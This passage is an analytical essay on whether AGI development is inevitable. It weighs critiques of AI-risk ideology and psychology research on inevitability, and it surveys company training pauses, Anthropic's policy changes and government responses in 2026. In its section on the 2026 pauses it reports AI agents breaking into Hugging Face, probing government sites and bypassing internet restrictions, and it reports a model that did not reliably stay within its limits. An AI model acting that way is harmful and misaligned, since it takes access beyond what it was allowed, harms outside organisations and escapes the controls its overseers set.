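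The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler searched for the laws of planetary motion partly to understand God's design, but others could check his laws against observations. If the AI research loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, progress will accelerate whether or not its builders are religious or greedy. Critics therefore still have to examine the arguments, which Grba does less carefully than he traces their history. He objects that a program designed for one goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument only requires domination to be a useful means to whatever goal the program has.

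The origins of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. If a hundred researchers expect AGI soon, their agreement means much more if they examined separate evidence than if they read the same books, work for the same few companies and would lose money by changing their minds. O'Sullivan points out that organisations connected with effective altruism have paid for research posts and advised governments. That is a good reason to consult a wider range of people, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

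The ideological critique also exaggerates how closely these beliefs go together. The seven movements that Gebru and Torres group together include both people racing to build AGI and people trying to stop it. Yudkowsky belongs to several of them, and he has called for a worldwide halt, which is far stricter than anything the companies have accepted.

### Does talk of inevitability weaken support for regulation?

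O'Sullivan claims that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Leo Marx made much the same prediction about technology in general. The claim is plausible, but neither O'Sullivan nor the other critics cite an experiment that tests it, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared headlines about different risks and benefits of AI, but did not vary whether AI's arrival seemed avoidable.

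Psychologists have studied how people react to other things that seem inevitable. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had people read about a proposal to lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a comparison group, people who read that the lower limits would definitely take effect viewed them more favourably, while people who read that there was a small chance they would not take effect viewed them less favourably.

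If attitudes to AI work the same way, people could oppose superintelligence less when told that it will certainly come, and more when told that it will probably come. But the comparison may not hold, because speed limits are a familiar restriction that governments impose, while superintelligence is an unfamiliar technology that companies want to build. A direct test would give three groups the same description of AI's risks and benefits. One group would also read that nobody can stop superintelligence, another would read that governments could stop it, and the third would read nothing more. Researchers could then compare the groups' support for particular laws and their willingness to sign a petition or write to a politician. Until someone does this, the claim that talk of inevitability discourages regulation is only a reasonable hypothesis.

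### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the companies that had done most to speed up AI also stopped some of their own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped far more work, pausing training of its latest models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents during the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits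 set for it.

Anthropic acted too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These decisions are difficult to reconcile with hard determinism, since managers were able to stop the work and did. But they were mostly reacting to failures that had already happened, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A purely selfish company might have done the same, because agents that break into other organisations' computers can lead to lawsuits and official investigations. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the August hold on its largest run.

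The effect of competition was clearer in what the companies would not do alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in the position shown in the table, afraid to pause while its rival raced, would want that condition.

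Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) followed the same pattern. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two proposals need other participants. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. If evaluators can confirm that a rival has paused, they might make a joint pause possible between companies that would both prefer one. They would help much less if each company would gain more by racing while the other paused.

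The companies continued to release models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new leading model on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Governments could have changed these incentives by imposing the same limits on everyone, but President Trump refused. The Associated Press reported his promise not to hold the technology back in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds no penalty for a company that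 decides to race. It might still help companies trust one another if the auditors have enough access and publish what they find.

Trump's refusal is clearer evidence of a political choice than of AI being unstoppable. When a government could limit training but decides not to, its decision doesn't show that limits would fail. Rivalry with China gives the United States more to lose by limiting training alone, but it has left some room for agreement. In late September the two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI, and the American side also announced a channel for handling AI incidents, though neither measure limits what companies may build.

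Anthropic made the most significant decision when it postponed its next main training run until January. This went further than the earlier pauses because it delayed a future model. Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period, which would protect a cautious company from its rivals. But it could also help a leading company keep its lead, so Anthropic's support for it is not purely a sacrifice.

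Amodei wanted to slow down partly because he thought full recursive self-improvement might be near. The same belief had helped attract money and talent to the race. A forecast of a singularity can therefore encourage people both to build the technology and to restrain it. Heilbroner's version of determinism fits 2026 best, because commercial pressures were powerful and the institutions for guiding them were weak. By December the companies had shown that they could pause for weeks at a time, but the hardest test of Anthropic's delay would come if a competitor released a stronger model before January.
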